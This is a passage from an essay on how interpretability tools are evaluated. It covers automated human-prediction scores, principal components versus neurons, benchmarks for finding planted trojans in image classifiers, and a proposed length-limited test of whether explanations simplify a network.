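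Scores based on a network's answers are less prone to this problem, because an untrained network has no correct behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. MIB uses only combinations of model and task where the model is right at least 75 per cent of the time. Its random circuits come from trained networks, so beating them shows that a tool does better than guessing, but not that its findings depend on training. Tests that use interventions can still have this problem, because Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm with untrained models when they allowed complicated maps.

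### What people can predict

Researchers can test directly whether an explanation helps people. In a standard experiment for image networks, participants see several pictures that strongly activate a neuron and several that hardly activate it. They then see two new pictures and say which one activates the neuron more. If people usually get this right, the neuron counts as interpretable. Such experiments are expensive. One that covered 767 units (neurons or similar parts) in nine networks cost at least 12,000 dollars.

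Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that judges how similar two pictures look. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new picture q and a set of example pictures E. The program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

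where plus and minus stand for strongly and weakly activating pictures, and σ converts any number into a probability. The average of p over 20 such choices is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. Only α needs fitting to human data.

The score's correlation with people's results was 0.80 for single units. Zimmermann and colleagues consider 0.82 the most one could expect with so few human answers per unit. For averages over whole networks, the correlation was 0.98, though with only a handful of networks. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict in advance which units people would find easy or hard. They picked the units with the highest and lowest scores in two networks and tested them on 236 new participants, who found the high-scoring units much easier than random ones and the low-scoring units much harder.

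The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units.

This is good evidence that the score predicts how people do on the task, but the task is narrow. It uses only the pictures that activate a unit most and least, so a unit could score well even if its behaviour in between made no sense. A participant can also succeed without being able to say what the unit responds to or knowing whether it affects the network's answer. The explanation is a set of pictures, and its length doesn't affect the score.

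Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, measured both how easily people could interpret an explanation and how much of the network it covered. They compared the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the principal components of its activations, which are directions ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. A relatively small number of components captured much of the variation and strongly affected the network's behaviour. People also found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons.

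This is closer to a test of simplification than most, because it measures whether a few things people can understand account for much of what the network does. But counting components leaves out how much information it takes to specify each one. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, naming a neuron takes 12 bits, while writing down a component takes 4,096 numbers. The result also doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In MIB, principal components were generally no better than neurons for locating variables in language models, possibly because the directions with the most variation needn't be the ones that carry a particular variable.

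### Should a tool help engineers?

Räuker, Ho, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, think that most evaluation of this kind measures the wrong thing. They surveyed over 300 works and concluded that interpretability research was largely unproductive because it rarely produced anything engineers could use. They say researchers often mistake hypotheses for conclusions. In their view, the weakest evidence is looking at a picture that excites a neuron and saying that it looks like a dog. Testing a prediction is better, and the best evidence is showing that a tool helps somebody do something useful, such as finding a fault in a network.

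Some benchmarks measure whether a tool helps people find faults planted in a network. Casper and colleagues built one in 2023 by planting 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan makes the network give a wrong answer, chosen by whoever planted it, when a hidden trigger appears in a picture. They tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer, and these often failed to highlight the trigger, even in pictures that contained it.

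Such a test is hard to pass with a false explanation that sounds good. It also partly measures simplicity, because people have limited time and can't use an explanation that takes too long to work through. Anyone who believes that interpretability will make AI systems safer should want tools to pass tests like this.

However, a tool can be useful without explaining how a network works. Suppose somebody plants a trojan in the adding network by training it to answer 0 whenever the first number is 77. The quickest way to find the fault is to tabulate the network's answers to all 12,769 inputs and check them, which turns up 112 errors, all in the same row. The table is then the most useful tool available, and the circles don't help until someone works out how the trojan interferes with them. Similarly, prompts steer language models better than edited activations do, but they don't explain how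 the models produce their answers.

An explanation can also be good without being useful. Nanda and colleagues' account of the adding network is one of the best explanations in the field, but it doesn't help anyone add numbers or repair a product. Räuker and colleagues would probably not dismiss it, since they list reverse-engineering a network as an example of useful work and agree that some exploratory research is valuable. But a broader definition of usefulness makes the criterion less selective.

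Finding faults and simplifying behaviour are more closely related in large networks. Nobody can list a language model's answers to every possible prompt, so someone looking for an unknown fault needs an account that covers many prompts at once. But a tool could find a planted fault's trigger by searching for inputs that make the network misbehave, without explaining what happens inside it. Finding planted faults is a good test of whether a tool reveals something true, but it doesn't measure whether the network has become simpler to describe.

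### A test for simplification

One could score simplification directly by fixing how long an explanation may be and measuring how much it predicts. The pieces exist already. MIB compares circuits at several sizes, FIND runs the code that tools submit, and the work on MDL-SAEs counts bits. Put together, the test might run as follows:

1. The organisers choose a network, a behaviour, a code and a limit of, say, 1,000 bits.
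2. A tool submits an explanation within the limit, including any dictionary, map or labels that it needs.
3. A fixed program reads the explanation and predicts the network's outputs *without access to its weights*.
4. The organisers score the predictions on inputs and interventions that they kept secret until then.

The third step is what excludes the copy, since a program with access to the weights could simply run the network.

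The score means little without comparisons, and the first is with a lookup table as long as the explanation. For the adding network, a table of 1,000 bits can store 146 answers, about 1 per cent of the total, while the rule gets every answer right with 72 bits. At 87,100 bits the table contains every answer and is as accurate as the rule, so the organisers should report results for a range of length limits.

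Interventions then distinguish the rule from the account of the circles. There are 30 ways to delete some but not all of the five frequencies, which gives about 383,000 new results that would take 2.6 million bits to list. The rule doesn't predict these results, but the account of the circles predicts how the scores change with each deletion, using the same description as before. Its predictions wouldn't be perfect, because the formula captures only 95 per cent of the variance in the scores, and the test would show how many answers that affects.

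The second comparison is a distilled network that fits within the limit. At 8 bits per weight, 1,000 bits allow only 125 weights, so a network of this size would probably add badly. With a larger limit, a distilled network might predict the outputs better than any explanation a person could read. The explanation could still be worth having, but not on the grounds that it was the shortest accurate description. A distilled network may do worse on interventions, because it has no frequency 42 to delete unless someone maps the original's parts to its own.

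The third is a network with random weights, which the tool explains in the same way and under the same limit. Some random networks are easy to predict because they give a few answers most of the time, so the organisers should measure the improvement over always guessing the most common answer. If that improvement is as large for the random network as for the trained one, the tool hasn't found anything that depends on training.

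An obvious weakness of the test is that its result depends on which program reads the explanation. The rule is short if the program has a built-in symbol for remainders, but any explanation would be short if the program had a symbol for "the circuit in this network". The organisers would therefore have to settle on the program before anyone chose the network. For language models, the natural reader would be another language model, which could use explanations written in ordinary words. But such a reader has already learned a great deal, and might complete the sentence about Mary and John correctly with no explanation. The organisers would have to score its predictions with and without the explanation, and count only the difference.

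A person could replace the program as the reader, with a limit on reading time instead of bits. The result would then depend on what that person already knew, as simplicity for a person always does. It would also show whether anybody could use a short description, which a test with the program can't show.
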